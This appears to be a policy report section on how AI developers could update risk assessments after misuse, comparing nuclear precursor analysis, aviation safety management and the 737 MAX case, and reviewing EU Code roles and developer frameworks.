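Misuse most clearly fails to meet the condition that there be no adversary. Publishing a way round a filter gives criminals something to try, whereas publishing a report on a faulty valve doesn't make other valves more likely to fail. Criminals also choose the weakest point, whereas a broken backup doesn't cause a pump to fail. The NRC keeps deliberate attacks out of these statistics. Its precursor programme doesn't evaluate security-related event reports, and in 2024 it left out a security finding at the Millstone plant because the finding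 didn't increase the risk of core damage. The system that AI developers might copy therefore mostly excludes deliberate attacks, the part of nuclear safety most like AI misuse.

Compulsory reporting is the only part of the nuclear system that legislators could introduce for AI. Even nuclear reporting has gaps, because a plant usually doesn't have to report a failure in only one of several parallel systems. The NRC can partly make up for this because it has at least two resident inspectors at every operating site. Eight of the ten precursors in 2024 came through inspection findings. AI developers have no resident inspectors, and the EU and state reporting rules leave out most near misses.

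A developer therefore can't expect a pooled rate of past misuse to predict future misuse the way a pump's record predicts its next failure. The other parts of the nuclear system depend less on stable statistics.

### Parts that a developer could use

The first screen needs only written criteria. The NRC's list names specific events, such as the failure of certain safety systems, and adds any other event that a reviewer's experience suggests could have led to core damage. A developer could likewise select every case in which a safeguard failed on a weapons topic or one person did the work of a team, plus any other case that worries an experienced investigator. The developer would have more reports than the NRC, and they would be less uniform, so the screen would make more mistakes.

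Precursor scoring could help rank attempts at catastrophic misuse, which has almost no completed cases to count. Suppose a developer's threat model has four obstacles to a biological attack: getting dangerous answers past the filters, obtaining materials, making the agent and releasing it. If an attacker has a 10% chance of overcoming each, the chance of overcoming all four is 1 in 10,000. If the police stop someone who has overcome the first two, that person had a 1 in 100 chance of overcoming the rest.

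But an attacker who has come this far is probably more capable than average, whereas a failed pump is little evidence of the operators' skill. If this attacker had a 30% chance of getting past each remaining obstacle, the score would be 9%, nine times as high. Developers should therefore treat misuse scores as rough and use them mainly to decide which cases to examine first.

The same method can estimate how much risk a broken safeguard added, even when nobody has attacked. Anthropic's filters for biological weapons didn't run on contractors' conversations for eleven months, much like the broken generator in the example above. The company could have estimated how many contractors might have tried to get dangerous help in that time, and how much more often they would have succeeded without the filters.

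The NRC acts on an event before it has a refined risk score. A separate programme estimates the risk within several days to help decide how strongly inspectors should respond. The precursor analysis takes longer and includes everything that was out of order at the time, even if it was unrelated to the original fault. A second analyst checks every evaluation, and the plant has 30 days to comment on a precursor. In 1998 the NRC's commissioners also insisted that such analysis stay independent of licensing. An AI developer could similarly produce a rough score in the first week and keep the full analysis independent of the team that wants to launch the next model.

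A maintained risk model is useful even when its numbers are poor. The NRC uses precursor analyses to find what its plant models omit, such as interactions between systems or ways operators could recover from a failure. An AI developer could find gaps in its own risk model by looking at misuse cases that fit none of its scenarios.

Sharing between companies would have mattered most in 1979, but AI developers would have to do it differently. The NRC publishes a database of every precursor since the programme began. A public database of working attacks on AI safeguards would be dangerous, so developers would need to send technical details only to those who can use them to fix a weakness. Somebody would also have to work out who else has the same weakness, tell them directly, and check that they have acted, because, as Davis-Besse illustrates, making the information available isn't enough.

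### The PRA for AI framework

Wisakanto and colleagues, at the Center for AI Risk Management & Alignment, have adapted PRA for AI without relying on component failure rates. They compare assessing modern AI to modelling a control system whose logic could rewrite itself while running. Their framework covers more kinds of risk in somewhat less depth, and they provide a workbook for applying it.

Assessors first look for hazards in four categories: what the system can do, what it knows, what its tools and surroundings allow, and which parts of society it could harm. For each item, they ask what would become possible if that item reached its highest plausible level while everything else stayed the same. For example, an assessor might imagine the system knowing as much about computer security as it plausibly could, and discover an attack that was previously out of reach.

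They then trace the steps from the system to the harm, working forwards and backwards. They estimate likelihood and severity in broad bands, such as orders of magnitude, and record the evidence and assumptions behind each judgement. The workbook combines the results into a report card. The bands suit AI misuse better than a failure rate with two significant figures, but they can hide gradual changes.

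Jackson and colleagues call the framework "robust and defensible", but Wisakanto also co-wrote their paper, so the assessment is not independent.

The framework uses field evidence mainly as an input to an assessment. Assessors can calibrate their estimates with observations from earlier deployments of comparable systems and consult incident databases for hazards they have missed. Wisakanto and colleagues describe a loop in which theory suggests what to test and the results correct the theory. This loop runs within a single assessment, so misuse evidence that arrives afterwards doesn't restart it. A developer could check which documented assumptions a new case contradicts, but it would need a trigger like those described earlier to begin another assessment.

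Wisakanto and colleagues also criticise the common assumption that AI harms will be rare and obvious, and that developers can patch them once they appear. Learning from experience depends on some version of this assumption, because someone has to notice a warning in time. The incident at Davis-Besse was such a warning, 18 months before Three Mile Island. Some kinds of AI misuse may come without one, leaving developers with only the analysis they did beforehand.

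## How airlines return safety data to risk assessment

Airlines in the United States must return to their risk assessments when monitoring reveals a new hazard or a safety measure that isn't working. The American AI laws don't include this duty. For airlines, it is part of the safety management system, the company-wide procedures for finding hazards, deciding which risks to accept and checking that the controls work. The duty doesn't depend on identical components or stable statistics, as a nuclear failure rate does, so AI developers could copy more of it. But revising a risk estimate doesn't always change the decision, as the US regulator's handling of the Boeing 737 MAX showed.

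### The four parts of the system

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a United Nations agency, sets the worldwide standard in Annex 19 to the Chicago Convention, the main treaty on civil aviation. The US version is Part 5 of the federal aviation regulations, set out in eCFR's *Safety Management Systems* (2015). The US regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), first applied Part 5 to airlines through its *Safety Management Systems for Domestic, Flag, and Supplemental Operations Certificate Holders*. In 2024 the FAA extended Part 5 to smaller operators and to aircraft manufacturers, most of which have until May 2027 to comply.

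Annex 19 and Part 5 have the same four components:

1. Safety policy: the company's safety objectives, who is accountable for them, and the rules on reporting hazards and on discipline.
2. Safety risk management: identifying hazards, estimating how likely and how severe their effects are, deciding whether the risk is acceptable, and designing controls.
3. Safety assurance: continuously checking whether those controls work in operation.
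4. Safety promotion: training staff, telling them about hazards and explaining why procedures have changed.

For an AI developer, the risk assessment before release corresponds to safety risk management, and post-market monitoring is the start of safety assurance.

### The compulsory return to risk assessment

Under Part 5, an airline must monitor its operations and their surroundings, audit its procedures, investigate incidents and follow up hazard warnings from outside the company. It then assesses its performance against its safety objectives, looking for controls that don't work and hazards it had missed. If it finds either, it must use "the safety risk management process described in subpart C" (Section 5.73(b)).

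Suppose an airline introduced a checklist to stop crews landing too fast at a mountain airport, but its flight data show that they still do. The checklist is an ineffective control, and retraining the crews without reassessing the risk would not be enough. The airline must analyse the hazard again, decide whether the risk is acceptable, and evaluate any new control before introducing it.

Part 5 also requires the same process for new systems, changes to existing systems and new operating procedures, so both changes like these and new evidence trigger it. Part 5 sets no deadline for returning to risk assessment and leaves the company to define acceptable risk. Section 5.75 requires procedures for correcting poor safety performance, but no level of risk automatically stops an aircraft from flying.

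Each company must name an accountable executive who has final authority over its operations, controls the money and staff they need, and is ultimately responsible for safety performance. This executive must make sure the safety management system works throughout the company, and must sign, communicate and regularly review the safety policy, which must identify the levels of management that may accept a risk. The executive must also regularly review safety performance and direct action where it is substandard. Because the executive controls the money, they can fund a replacement when they learn that a control has failed.

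### Where the data come from

Airlines combine automatic measurements with accounts from the people involved. Four sources matter most in the United States:

| Source | What it contains | Protection for the people involved |
|---|---|---|
| Flight-data monitoring | Speed, height and many other measurements from ordinary flights; software picks out flights that went outside normal limits | The FAA does not use data from approved programmes to punish the airline or its staff, except for criminal or deliberate acts |
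| Employee reports to the company | Mistakes, hazards and suggestions, in the employee's own words | Part 5 requires a confidential system that staff can use "without concern of reprisal" |
| NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System | Voluntary reports from pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and cabin crew across the industry | NASA removes identifying details, and the FAA normally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the person reports it within ten days |
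| Pooled industry analysis | Flight data and employee reports from many airlines | Analysts work with data that do not identify the airline or the crew |

Flight data can show that an aircraft landed too fast, while the pilot's report may explain that a late instruction from a controller left no time to slow down. Pooling these records across airlines helps identify hazards that any one airline rarely encounters. If 40 airlines each have one such landing at the same airport in a year, each may blame bad luck, but an analyst with all 40 cases would investigate the airport as a possible cause.

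NASA's system grew out of an accident that a shared report might have prevented. In December 1974 a TWA airliner hit a mountain near Washington after its crew misunderstood a clearance to approach, and all 92 people on board died. About six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had narrowly missed the same mountain after the same misunderstanding. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's, much as the lesson of Davis-Besse did not reach Three Mile Island. The FAA started a reporting programme in 1975, but pilots were reluctant to report their mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences, so NASA, which has no power to punish them, took over the reports in 1976.

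The FAA's waiver does not cover crimes, accidents or deliberate violations. Without the waiver, people would have the most reason to report mistakes that somebody else had already seen, so the airline would learn little. Better protection can therefore increase the number of reports even if the danger has not changed, just as a better detector increases the number of known misuse cases.

### Performance indicators and alert levels

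Airlines track numbers called safety performance indicators to find out whether a risk is changing. When an indicator reaches a value called an alert level, the airline must investigate. ICAO's guidance suggests setting alert levels using the indicator's past average and standard deviation, which measures how much the indicator normally varies.

Suppose an airline tracks unstable approaches, in which an aircraft comes in too fast, too high or badly lined up with the runway. Over the past year, the monthly rate averaged 20 per 1,000 flights, with a standard deviation of 3. The alert levels, set at one, two and three standard deviations above the average, are 23, 26 and 29. The airline investigates if the rate exceeds 29 in one month, 26 in two months in a row, or 23 in three months in a row.

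The figures for the next three months are 24, 25 and 24. No single one would trigger an alert, but three in a row above 23 do. If nothing had changed, and the monthly figures varied independently along a bell curve, any given three months would all be above 23 only about once in 250 times. Because the airline chose the alert levels beforehand, no manager has to decide under pressure whether 24 is worrying. The investigation may find a harmless cause, such as a month of storms. If it finds that a control is ineffective, Section 5.73(b) applies.

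### The 737 MAX after the first crash

The FAA has a similar procedure for aircraft already in service. On 29 October 2018 a Lion Air 737 MAX crashed shortly after taking off from Jakarta, killing 189 people. A faulty sensor had repeatedly set off MCAS, software that pushes the aircraft's nose down when it appears to be pointing too high.

The FAA reacted quickly at first. It received an analysis of the flight recorder's data on 4 November and made a preliminary risk assessment the next day (FAA, 2020). On 7 November it issued an interim emergency directive that required crews to follow a revised procedure if the nose kept dropping. The FAA also told Boeing to address the software.

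On 3 December the FAA calculated the risk of further accidents, according to the *Final Committee Report* by the majority staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure. The agency estimated that without a software fix, the MAX could have more than 15 fatal crashes over 30 years, with over 2,900 deaths, even with the directive in force. It assumed a fleet of 4,800 aircraft and that one pilot in 100 would fail to react properly when MCAS misfired. An FAA review board in Seattle considered the analysis on 11 December.

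The MAX stayed in service after the first crash, and Boeing delivered nearly 150 more before the second, bringing the fleet to 387. On 10 March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed near Addis Ababa, killing 157 people. The FAA grounded the MAX on 13 March, after satellite data and evidence from the crash site suggested a link between the two accidents.

### Why the new estimate changed so little

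One fatal crash every two years sounds intolerable, but the FAA expected a fix by July 2019. Insurance Journal (2020) reports that Boeing was working towards an even earlier target of 12 April for the software redesign. The risk looks much smaller over such a short wait. If all 4,800 aircraft flew for the full 30 years, 15 crashes would mean one in every

4,800 × 30 ÷ 15 = 9,600 aircraft-years

A fleet of 387 would fly about 220 aircraft-years between 3 December and 1 July, with roughly a 2% chance of a crash. The same estimate can therefore look alarming over decades but tolerable over months. The FAA may not have reasoned this way, and a smaller average fleet over the 30 years would mean a higher risk per aircraft.

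The estimate also depended heavily on the assumption about how many pilots would fail to react properly. If one in ten failed and everything else stayed the same, there would be 150 crashes over 30 years and about a 20% chance of a crash before July.

There was little evidence for the figure of one in 100. On the Lion Air aircraft's previous flight, another crew had met the same fault, switched off the motor that moves the tail surface and landed safely. The FAA concluded that an average crew could handle the problem. But the next crew did not, and one success in two flights is weak support for a 99% success rate, even if the directive later improved the odds. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure adds that a Boeing test pilot had responded too slowly in a simulator, and says it found no evidence that Boeing had told the FAA about this.

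AVweb's *DOT’s Third FAA Review Suggests ‘Lessons Learned’ From 737 Max* reports that the Transportation Department's inspector general later found that the method's guidance was a decade old and that it lacked quantifiable data on human behaviour. According to The Columbian's *Independent report recommends changes after FAA’s faulty 737 MAX risk assessment*, a National Academies panel made 13 recommendations for improving the risk-assessment process, although the FAA declined to discuss the December 2018 assessment with the panel.

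Better data might have produced a higher estimate, but the FAA would not necessarily have grounded the aircraft in response. According to HSToday, the inspector general found that the FAA's steps after the accidents followed its process for assessing risk after an event. That process lets experts and managers skip steps so that, as the FAA put it, "safety — not rigid procedures — drives the agency's actions". This flexibility probably helped the FAA issue its directive within nine days of the first crash, but it also meant that a prediction of 15 crashes did not oblige anyone to act. The calculation doesn't appear to have changed the plan, since the directive was already in force and Boeing was working on the software.

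The result may not have reached the top of the agency either. Ali Bahrami, the FAA's head of aviation safety, told congressional staff that he was not familiar with the details of the calculation. In February 2019, he and other FAA officials described the Lion Air crash to two committee chairs as a "one-off".

Boeing had also missed a reason to reassess risk in 2016, the year before the FAA certified the MAX. It redesigned MCAS to have much more control over the aircraft, but it did not repeat its analysis of single and multiple failures, and its table of hazards still described the earlier version. Boeing told the FAA in December 2018 that this had not broken the rules, and the FAA reached the same conclusion after a review in early 2019. Part 5 did not apply to manufacturers at the time, but the FAA has since required Boeing to have a safety management system.

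### An equivalent clause for AI developers

A version of Section 5.73(b) for AI would need the deadline that Part 5 lacks, and a rule for what happens when the new estimate is too high. It might read:

> If a developer finds that an assumption in a model's risk assessment is wrong, or that a safeguard is less effective than the assessment assumed, it must reassess the affected risk within 30 days. Until the accountable executive has signed the new assessment, the developer may not give more people access to the model or release another model whose assessment relies on the same assumption. If the new estimate exceeds the limit the developer set before release, the developer must restrict the model until the estimate is below that limit.

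In the extortion example, the report about the lone criminal would start the 30-day period. If the estimate then rose from $0.2 million to $1.8 million a year, the model would stay on the market with a corrected assessment under a $5 million limit, but the developer would have to restrict it under a $1 million limit. A similar clause for the MAX would have stopped deliveries while the FAA recalculated the risk, and the FAA would have had to decide before the crash how much risk was too much.

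To keep trivial errors from holding up a launch, the clause could cover only assumptions whose failure might change the verdict, provided the developer lists them before release. A more serious problem is that a binding limit gives analysts a reason to choose inputs that keep the estimate below it. If 15 predicted crashes had meant an automatic grounding, people at Boeing and the FAA would have had much more reason to argue about the one-pilot-in-100 assumption. Someone independent of the product team should therefore check the few inputs that affect the result most.

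### Where the comparison with misuse breaks down

Pilots report their mistakes partly because they share the danger and want the next crew to avoid it. A criminal who has found a way around an AI system's filter wants to keep using it, and so has a reason not to report it. Protection from punishment like that given to pilots who report to NASA's system wouldn't change this, because it excludes deliberate violations, and misuse is deliberate by definition.

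Investigators, contractors who review conversations, outside researchers, victims, and staff at companies that build on the model are the people who notice misuse and could report it. Two rules in Part 5 are useful for them. The first lets employees report any hazard or concern, however small, while California's AI law protects reports of specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. The second requires aircraft manufacturers to send the FAA a summary of their confidential reports every six months. In California, reports from a developer's anonymous channel go to its own officers and directors.

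Exposure is also hard to measure. An airline knows how many flights it operated, any of which could have ended in an unstable approach, whereas an AI developer knows how many people used its model, but few of them would ever attempt extortion. If the developer finds 100 attempts among 10 million users, the rate is 10 per million. If 10 million office workers then sign up, the rate falls to 5 per million, although the same criminals are attacking the same number of victims. Nobody has a count of attackers, which would be a better denominator.

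Alert levels also work only when there are enough cases. Suppose a developer normally detects one extortion attempt a month, with random variation giving a standard deviation of about 1. An alert for counts more than three standard deviations above the average would require at least five cases in a month. Even if the true rate doubled, there would be only about a 5% chance of reaching that number in any given month. The rule about consecutive months would help a little, but alert levels suit common frauds much better than rare attacks, for which a single case that contradicts a listed assumption is a better trigger.

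Airlines also have more to lose than AI developers if they neglect their safety management systems. They can't fly passengers without a certificate from the FAA, and they must show on request that their system meets the rules. AI developers need no such certificate to release a model, and neither the EU's AI Office nor the auditors in Illinois have to approve their systems for learning from misuse beforehand.

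Reliable certification depends on the regulator understanding the product. Insurance Journal reports that the FAA first reserved the right to review MCAS, then delegated final approval to Boeing. DOT OIG's *Weaknesses in FAA’s Certification and Delegation Processes Hindered Its Oversight* adds that the FAA did not completely understand Boeing's safety assessments of the software until after the first accident. An AI regulator that received only the developer's finished risk assessment would be in a similar position.

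### Proposals for a neutral reporting body

Jackson and colleagues report that participants in the 2026 workshop on risk modelling proposed an AI counterpart to NASA's system, a trusted third party, independent of government and industry, that would help organisations share information about risks. The participants cited NASA's system as a response to companies' reluctance to give data directly to regulators. The paper also calls for an information sharing and analysis centre for AI, a neutral repository through which companies could quickly warn each other of threats.

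NASA's reporting system is only a loose comparison for AI. NASA is a government agency, so its success is evidence for keeping reports away from the body that punishes, but not from government altogether. Most of its reports come from individuals, whereas a company that shares its misuse cases has different worries, such as lawsuits, bad publicity and helping a competitor. Pooled airline data are a closer precedent for sharing between developers, while NASA's system is a better model for reports from contractors and researchers. An AI body could run both kinds of system, but it would need separate rules for each.

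Both channels would be most useful for near misses, which the EU Code and the state laws rarely require developers to report. Suppose a contractor notices that a model helped someone through most of a dangerous laboratory procedure before a filter stopped the conversation. The contractor could tell the neutral body without naming the developer's staff. Analysts could then check for similar reports about other models and warn every developer whose safeguards might have the same gap.

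Removing names, as NASA does, would not make a working attack safe to publish. The workshop participants favoured sharing general findings with many people and detailed scenarios only with trusted technical organisations. They also thought a risk model's structure was often more useful to share than its exact numbers, which are more sensitive and less likely to apply elsewhere. In the extortion example, other developers could use the finding that the crime no longer takes a skilled team, but the figure of 11.7 attempts a year would be of little use for a model with different users.

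Participants also suggested that institutions could collect incident reports and usage data and use them to trigger reviews of risk models. A neutral body could send such a warning but, like NASA, could not make anyone act on it. The warning would lead to a reassessment only if the developer already had a duty to treat credible outside evidence like its own. Part 5 imposes such a duty by requiring companies to investigate hazard notifications from external sources.

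## Who inside a developer is responsible for the update

An airline has one accountable executive for its whole safety system. At an AI developer, updating a risk assessment after misuse involves five tasks, and different people may be responsible for each:

1. Finding misuse: noticing a case and recording the facts.
2. Interpreting it: working out which assumption in the threat model the case supports or contradicts.
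3. Revising the estimate: changing the parameter and the total risk that depends on it.
4. Deciding whether the revised risk is acceptable.
5. Checking that people did the other four tasks, and did them properly.

Investigating misuse and modelling risk call for different skills. An investigator who can trace a criminal through server logs may never have worked with a probability distribution, and a risk modeller may not recognise a stolen access key. Participants in the 2026 workshop on risk modelling noticed a similar split. According to Jackson and colleagues, a good risk model needs specialists in the relevant field and people who understand how AI changes an attacker's work in practice, and one team doesn't always have both.

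A head of product is a poor choice to produce the risk estimate, because they lose revenue if a high estimate leads to restrictions.

But when the tasks are divided, findings get lost between teams. Suppose four teams hold the first four tasks, and each handover loses one relevant finding in ten. After three handovers, about 73% of the findings (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9) reach the person who decides. If one team does the first three tasks, there is only one handover and 90% reach that person. A developer should therefore separate two tasks only where combining them would bias the result.

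### The four roles in the EU Code

Measure 8.1 of the EU Code requires signatories to define who is responsible for managing systemic risk at every level of the company. Samwald and colleagues name four roles and suggest who should hold each:

| Role | What it involves | Suggested holder |
|---|---|---|
| Oversight | Overseeing how the company assesses and reduces risk | A board committee, such as a risk or audit committee, or an independent council |
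| Ownership | Managing the risks and the response to serious incidents | Executives who run the activities that create the risk, such as the head of research or the head of product, with operational managers under them |
| Support and monitoring | Helping the owners manage risk, monitoring how they do it, and conducting risk assessments | At least one executive, such as a chief risk officer, who does not also run research or product |
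| Assurance | Telling the board or an independent body whether the company's processes are adequate | A head of internal audit or similar, with outside help as appropriate |

These roles resemble the three-lines model, a common way for companies to divide risk management. The first line runs the business, takes the risks and makes the decisions. The second line advises and challenges the first. The third line, usually internal audit, gives the board an independent opinion on both. In the Code, the heads of research and product are the first line, the chief risk officer is the second, and the auditors are the third.

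A signatory may allocate these responsibilities in whatever way suits its structure, but if it follows the Code's whole pattern, as appropriate for its models' risks, it is presumed to have fulfilled Measure 8.1. The rule against the chief risk officer also running research or product is a condition of that presumption. A company whose head of research also supervises the risk assessments has not automatically broken its commitment, but it has to justify the arrangement. Smaller companies need only one executive for support and monitoring, and the Code does not repeat the rule against combining roles for them.

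With this separation, the people who gain most from a release don't make the estimate. But the chief risk officer may still report to a chief executive who wants the product launched, and Measure 8.1 doesn't directly address analysts who work for the chief risk officer one month and the research department the next.

Measure 8.1 also suggests different executives for incident response and risk assessment, so evidence from an incident may not reach the people who assess risk. In the extortion example, the head of product's staff would ban the account and repair the filter, while the analysts who could revise the estimate work for the chief risk officer. The measure doesn't require anyone to send them the case file. Measure 8.2 helps somewhat, because it requires that everyone with a role in managing risk have appropriate resources, including staff, money, computing power and access to information.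 The analysts could therefore ask for the file if they knew it existed.

The Code is also unclear about who decides whether a risk is acceptable. Its glossary treats that decision as part of risk assessment. But under Measure 8.1 the owners manage the assessment process, while the chief risk officer is responsible for conducting assessments, so the decision could belong to either. The developer must assign it and tell the AI Office. The developer's framework must describe how it has allocated these responsibilities, and each Model Report must describe how the developer decided to proceed.

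### What four developers have published

Most public information about these roles comes from the developers' frameworks. Stelling and colleagues examined the versions current in 2025. The frameworks at Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta were clearer about how the company decides on a release than about who brings in evidence afterwards.

| | Who decides | Who advises or challenges | Who checks |
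|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | Internal teams and outside experts, largely at the company's discretion | An outside reviewer, about once a year, on procedure only |
| OpenAI | The company's leadership; the board can reverse its decisions | The Safety Advisory Group | Outside testers of safeguards and security; no internal audit role |
| Google DeepMind | Several internal councils take part; no named owner for each risk | The framework has no clear challenge function | A review process with no named reviewer |
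| Meta | A leadership team | Outside experts "where relevant" | No internal audit role |

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer approved decisions on training and release and also oversaw the company's compliance with its policy. Stelling and colleagues could not tell whether the job belonged to the first line or the second. The difference matters for misuse evidence because an officer who approved a release would later have to judge whether new evidence had undermined the case for it. The company's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body outside the board, received the reports behind these decisions. Staff could report breaches of the policy anonymously to the officer, or go to the board if the complaint was about the officer. Under Anthropic's 2026 policy, the chief executive and the officer approve the Risk Reports.

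OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group already did something close to revising a risk estimate. It reviewed two reports on a model's capabilities and safeguards, assessed the remaining risk, and made recommendations, though the company's leadership could also decide without it. The reports covered test results and planned safeguards, but the group could also consider "all other relevant materials", which would let it review misuse cases if somebody sent them.

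Google DeepMind's framework most directly linked evidence from deployment to the argument that a model is safe. It stated that safety cases and safeguards "may be updated if deemed necessary by post-market monitoring". This permits an update but doesn't require one or identify who would judge it necessary.

Meta promised to observe its released models, check whether their safeguards were adequate and update its framework accordingly. Updating the framework would change the company's procedures, but not necessarily its risk estimate for any one model. Anthropic's 2025 policy was more specific. For models that needed its stricter ASL-3 safeguards, it required the company to state in advance what evidence would show that the model was operating within the accepted risk, and to define a process for reviewing that evidence.

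Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all publish findings from their threat-intelligence teams, but Stelling and colleagues mention no role for these teams when they describe who owns, advises on and audits risk decisions at the four companies. The teams may still brief risk analysts regularly, even if this isn't written into a public framework.

### How the frameworks scored

The December 2025 study by Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI, a research organisation, divides its 65 criteria into four equally weighted groups: risk identification, risk analysis and evaluation, risk treatment, and governance. A framework that doesn't mention a practice gets 0% for it, a bare acknowledgement gets 10%, a moderate treatment 50% and an exemplary one 100%. Wording such as "we may" scores lower than "we will". One researcher initially scored the first three groups, another scored governance, and two more reviewed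 all the scores. Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%.

To score well on one criterion, a company must commit to further risk modelling when monitoring after release reveals a new risk or a new route to a known one. A neighbouring criterion covers whether the company has a process for finding such risks.

| Company | Looks for new risks after release | Brings them into its risk models |
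|---|---|---|
| Meta | 50% | 75% |
| G42, a technology company in Abu Dhabi | 25% | 25% |
| OpenAI | 10% | 10% |
| Google DeepMind | 10% | 10% |
| Microsoft | 10% | 10% |
| Anthropic | 0% | 10% |
| Cohere | 50% | 0% |
| Amazon | 10% | 0% |
| xAI | 10% | 0% |
| Nvidia | 10% | 0% |
| Magic | 0% | 0% |
| Naver | 0% | 0% |

Meta scored highest because it was prepared to add "entirely new risk domains" to its assessment and to design new tests for threat scenarios identified with experts. It lost marks for starting this process only once a model could carry out a whole threat scenario. For the companies at 10% or below, Stelling and colleagues give the general reason that their frameworks provided no clear path from discovering a new risk to updating the rest of their risk management.

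Cohere's two scores show that a finding can be lost between monitoring and risk modelling. Its framework described continuous monitoring to identify risks, mostly security weaknesses, but did not cover updating the risk models afterwards. This gap also affects evidence that companies produce themselves. No framework scored above 10% for feeding red-teaming results into risk models, even though the company controls when those results arrive and who receives them.

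The criterion covers new risks and new routes to harm, so it would probably cover the first case of extortion by one person, but not a tenfold rise in extortion by skilled teams. A company could score 100% on it and never correct its estimate of attempts per year. The criterion accounts for only about 0.6% of a company's overall score (half of a tenth of a half of a quarter), so a good overall score is almost no evidence that misuse findings reach the risk assessment.

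The scores are also based on written commitments rather than practice. The researchers disclose that SaferAI helped write G42's framework. They revised their text in 2026 but still scored Anthropic's May 2025 policy, which the company replaced in February 2026. Anthropic's 10% therefore doesn't reflect its newer duty to publish regular Risk Reports.

### Three possible owners of the estimate

Revising the estimate is the hardest of the five tasks to assign, because there are good reasons to give it to the threat-intelligence team, the team that wrote the risk assessment, or an independent risk function.

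Investigators know a misuse case best, including which details they confirmed and which they guessed, and they understand how criminals work. If they also revised the risk estimate, nobody would have to explain the case to another team. But they would have to estimate the probability that they detect an attempt, which measures their own performance. Suppose they find 12 extortion attempts in a year. If they believe they catch half of all attempts, they will estimate 24 a year, but if they believe they catch one in five, they will estimate 60. A team whose pride leads it to overestimate its detectors would therefore understate the risk. Investigators also have live attacks to stop, which will usually seem more urgent than updating a risk assessment.

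The team that wrote the assessment knows where each assumption came from and what else depends on it. If the assessment said that extortion "requires a skilled team" and one person then carried it out alone, this team would be the most likely to realise that the success rate and the choice of victims needed to be reviewed, as well as the number of attempts. It would also know which other models' assessments repeated the claim. But the team would be judging its own work, and the analyst who wrote the claim has a reason to call the new case an exception. If the team belongs to the research or product department, its managers may also want to avoid delaying a launch.

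An independent risk function, led by an executive who isn't responsible for product sales, has less to lose from a higher risk estimate. It can apply the same standard to every model, and the Code already suggests that it conduct risk assessments. However, it can revise an estimate only from the logs and case files that other departments send. Jackson and colleagues report a similar concern that small, specialised oversight bodies may work efficiently but struggle to win trust or get the information they need. Product managers may also start to treat risk as someone else's responsibility.

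In 2025, Stelling and colleagues found no framework with an established central function to coordinate all risk management. Nvidia came closest, scoring 50% because it has teams that manage risk and have the authority to intervene. Eight of the twelve companies scored 0% on having an executive risk officer.

An independent team is best placed to update the risk estimate, provided that it includes the analysts who write risk assessments and that an investigator confirms the facts of each case. This prevents the people who run the detectors from setting the detection probability and the people who sell the product from setting the risk. Preferably, the analyst who revises the assessment should not be the one who wrote it. A small developer without enough staff could let one person both find and interpret misuse, since combining those tasks adds only modest bias. However, the person who decides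 whether to keep selling the model should not produce or check the estimate.

Developers could copy most of this structure from one another. A company that adopted the best-scoring provision on every governance criterion would score 75% for governance, compared with a median of 20%. Microsoft, for instance, named senior executives to be responsible for risks, and G42 had a management committee that included its head of technology risk and its general counsel. OpenAI had a board committee that could review management's decisions, and the board itself could reverse them. At Naver, the board or its risk management committee made the final decisions.

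### Why the supporter should not be the auditor

Workshop participants argued that an organisation that provides services to a model developer should not later audit that developer. An evaluator that helped build a risk model would be assessing its own work, and might lose the developer as a client if it gave a poor assessment. The participants suggested drawing on independent verification and validation, an established practice in which people who did not build a system check that it meets its requirements and serves its intended purpose. They also wanted a pool of outside evaluators large enough to avoid conflicts of interest. Jackson and colleagues add random assignment of evaluators to their research agenda, which would stop a developer from picking the evaluator it expects to be most lenient.

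The argument was about separate organisations, but much of it applies to teams inside one company, and it shows a weakness in the Code's support and monitoring role. A chief risk officer can monitor how the head of product handles incidents, but can't independently check the risk estimates, because the officer's own department produces them. That check has to be part of the assurance role. Internal auditors are more independent, but the company still pays them, which is a good reason to bring in outsiders as well.

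Outside reviewers also need a mandate broad enough to assess the revised estimate itself. Anthropic's 2025 policy limited its roughly yearly outside review to "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes", so a reviewer could confirm that somebody had revised an estimate but not judge whether the new number made sense. That would require the case files and preferably independent evidence, such as a security company's list of extortion victims. In Illinois, the audits that start in 2028 could give outsiders access to such files if the developer commits to reassessment in its framework.

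### An allocation for the extortion example

Suppose the invented developer has found three extortion attempts by lone criminals in three months, one of them successful, and had set a limit of $5 million of expected harm a year before release. It could divide the work like this:

| Task | Who does it | What they do | What they hand on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding misuse | An investigator in the threat-intelligence team | Bans the accounts; records the model version, dates, victims and what remains unknown | The case files, to the risk function, even if engineers have already repaired the filter |
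| Interpreting it | The investigator and a cybercrime analyst from the risk function | Confirm that the criminals had no hacking background and needed the model; mark "takes a skilled team" as overturned in the register of assumptions | A signed note, with both views if they disagree |
| Revising the estimate | A risk analyst who did not write the original assessment | Takes the detection probability from the red team's planted accounts; raises expected harm from $0.2 million to $1.8 million a year, or $9 million with the most pessimistic prior | Both figures and the reasons for the gap, to the head of product and the chief risk officer |
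| Deciding whether the risk is acceptable | The head of product, with the chief risk officer's signature | Compare both figures with the limit; restrict access while the company pays for better evidence | The decision and the reasons, in an updated Model Report |
| Checking | Internal audit, and an outside auditor once a year | Trace the cases from the files to the Model Report and repeat the calculation | Their findings, to the board's risk committee |

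The $5 million limit lies between the two estimates, so the person who produces them should not also make the decision. A head of product who did both would be tempted to report $1.8 million and leave out the $9 million. Under this arrangement, the head of product can dispute the analyst's figures in writing but can't change them. If the head of product and the chief risk officer disagree, the chief executive decides and informs the risk committee. Only that committee can raise the limit, and it must record why.

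The investigator should receive a copy of the updated Model Report. The investigator is the person most likely to notice if it still contains the claim that extortion takes a skilled team, and should be able to take the matter directly to internal audit.

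## The delay between misuse findings and model releases

By the time the investigator in the extortion example receives the corrected Model Report, the developer may have released another model whose assessment repeats the old claim. Whether this happens depends on how long the correction takes and how often the developer releases models. The delay has six parts: detecting the misuse, investigating it, passing the findings to the people who assess risk, re-estimating the risk, approving the new assessment, and waiting for a public report.

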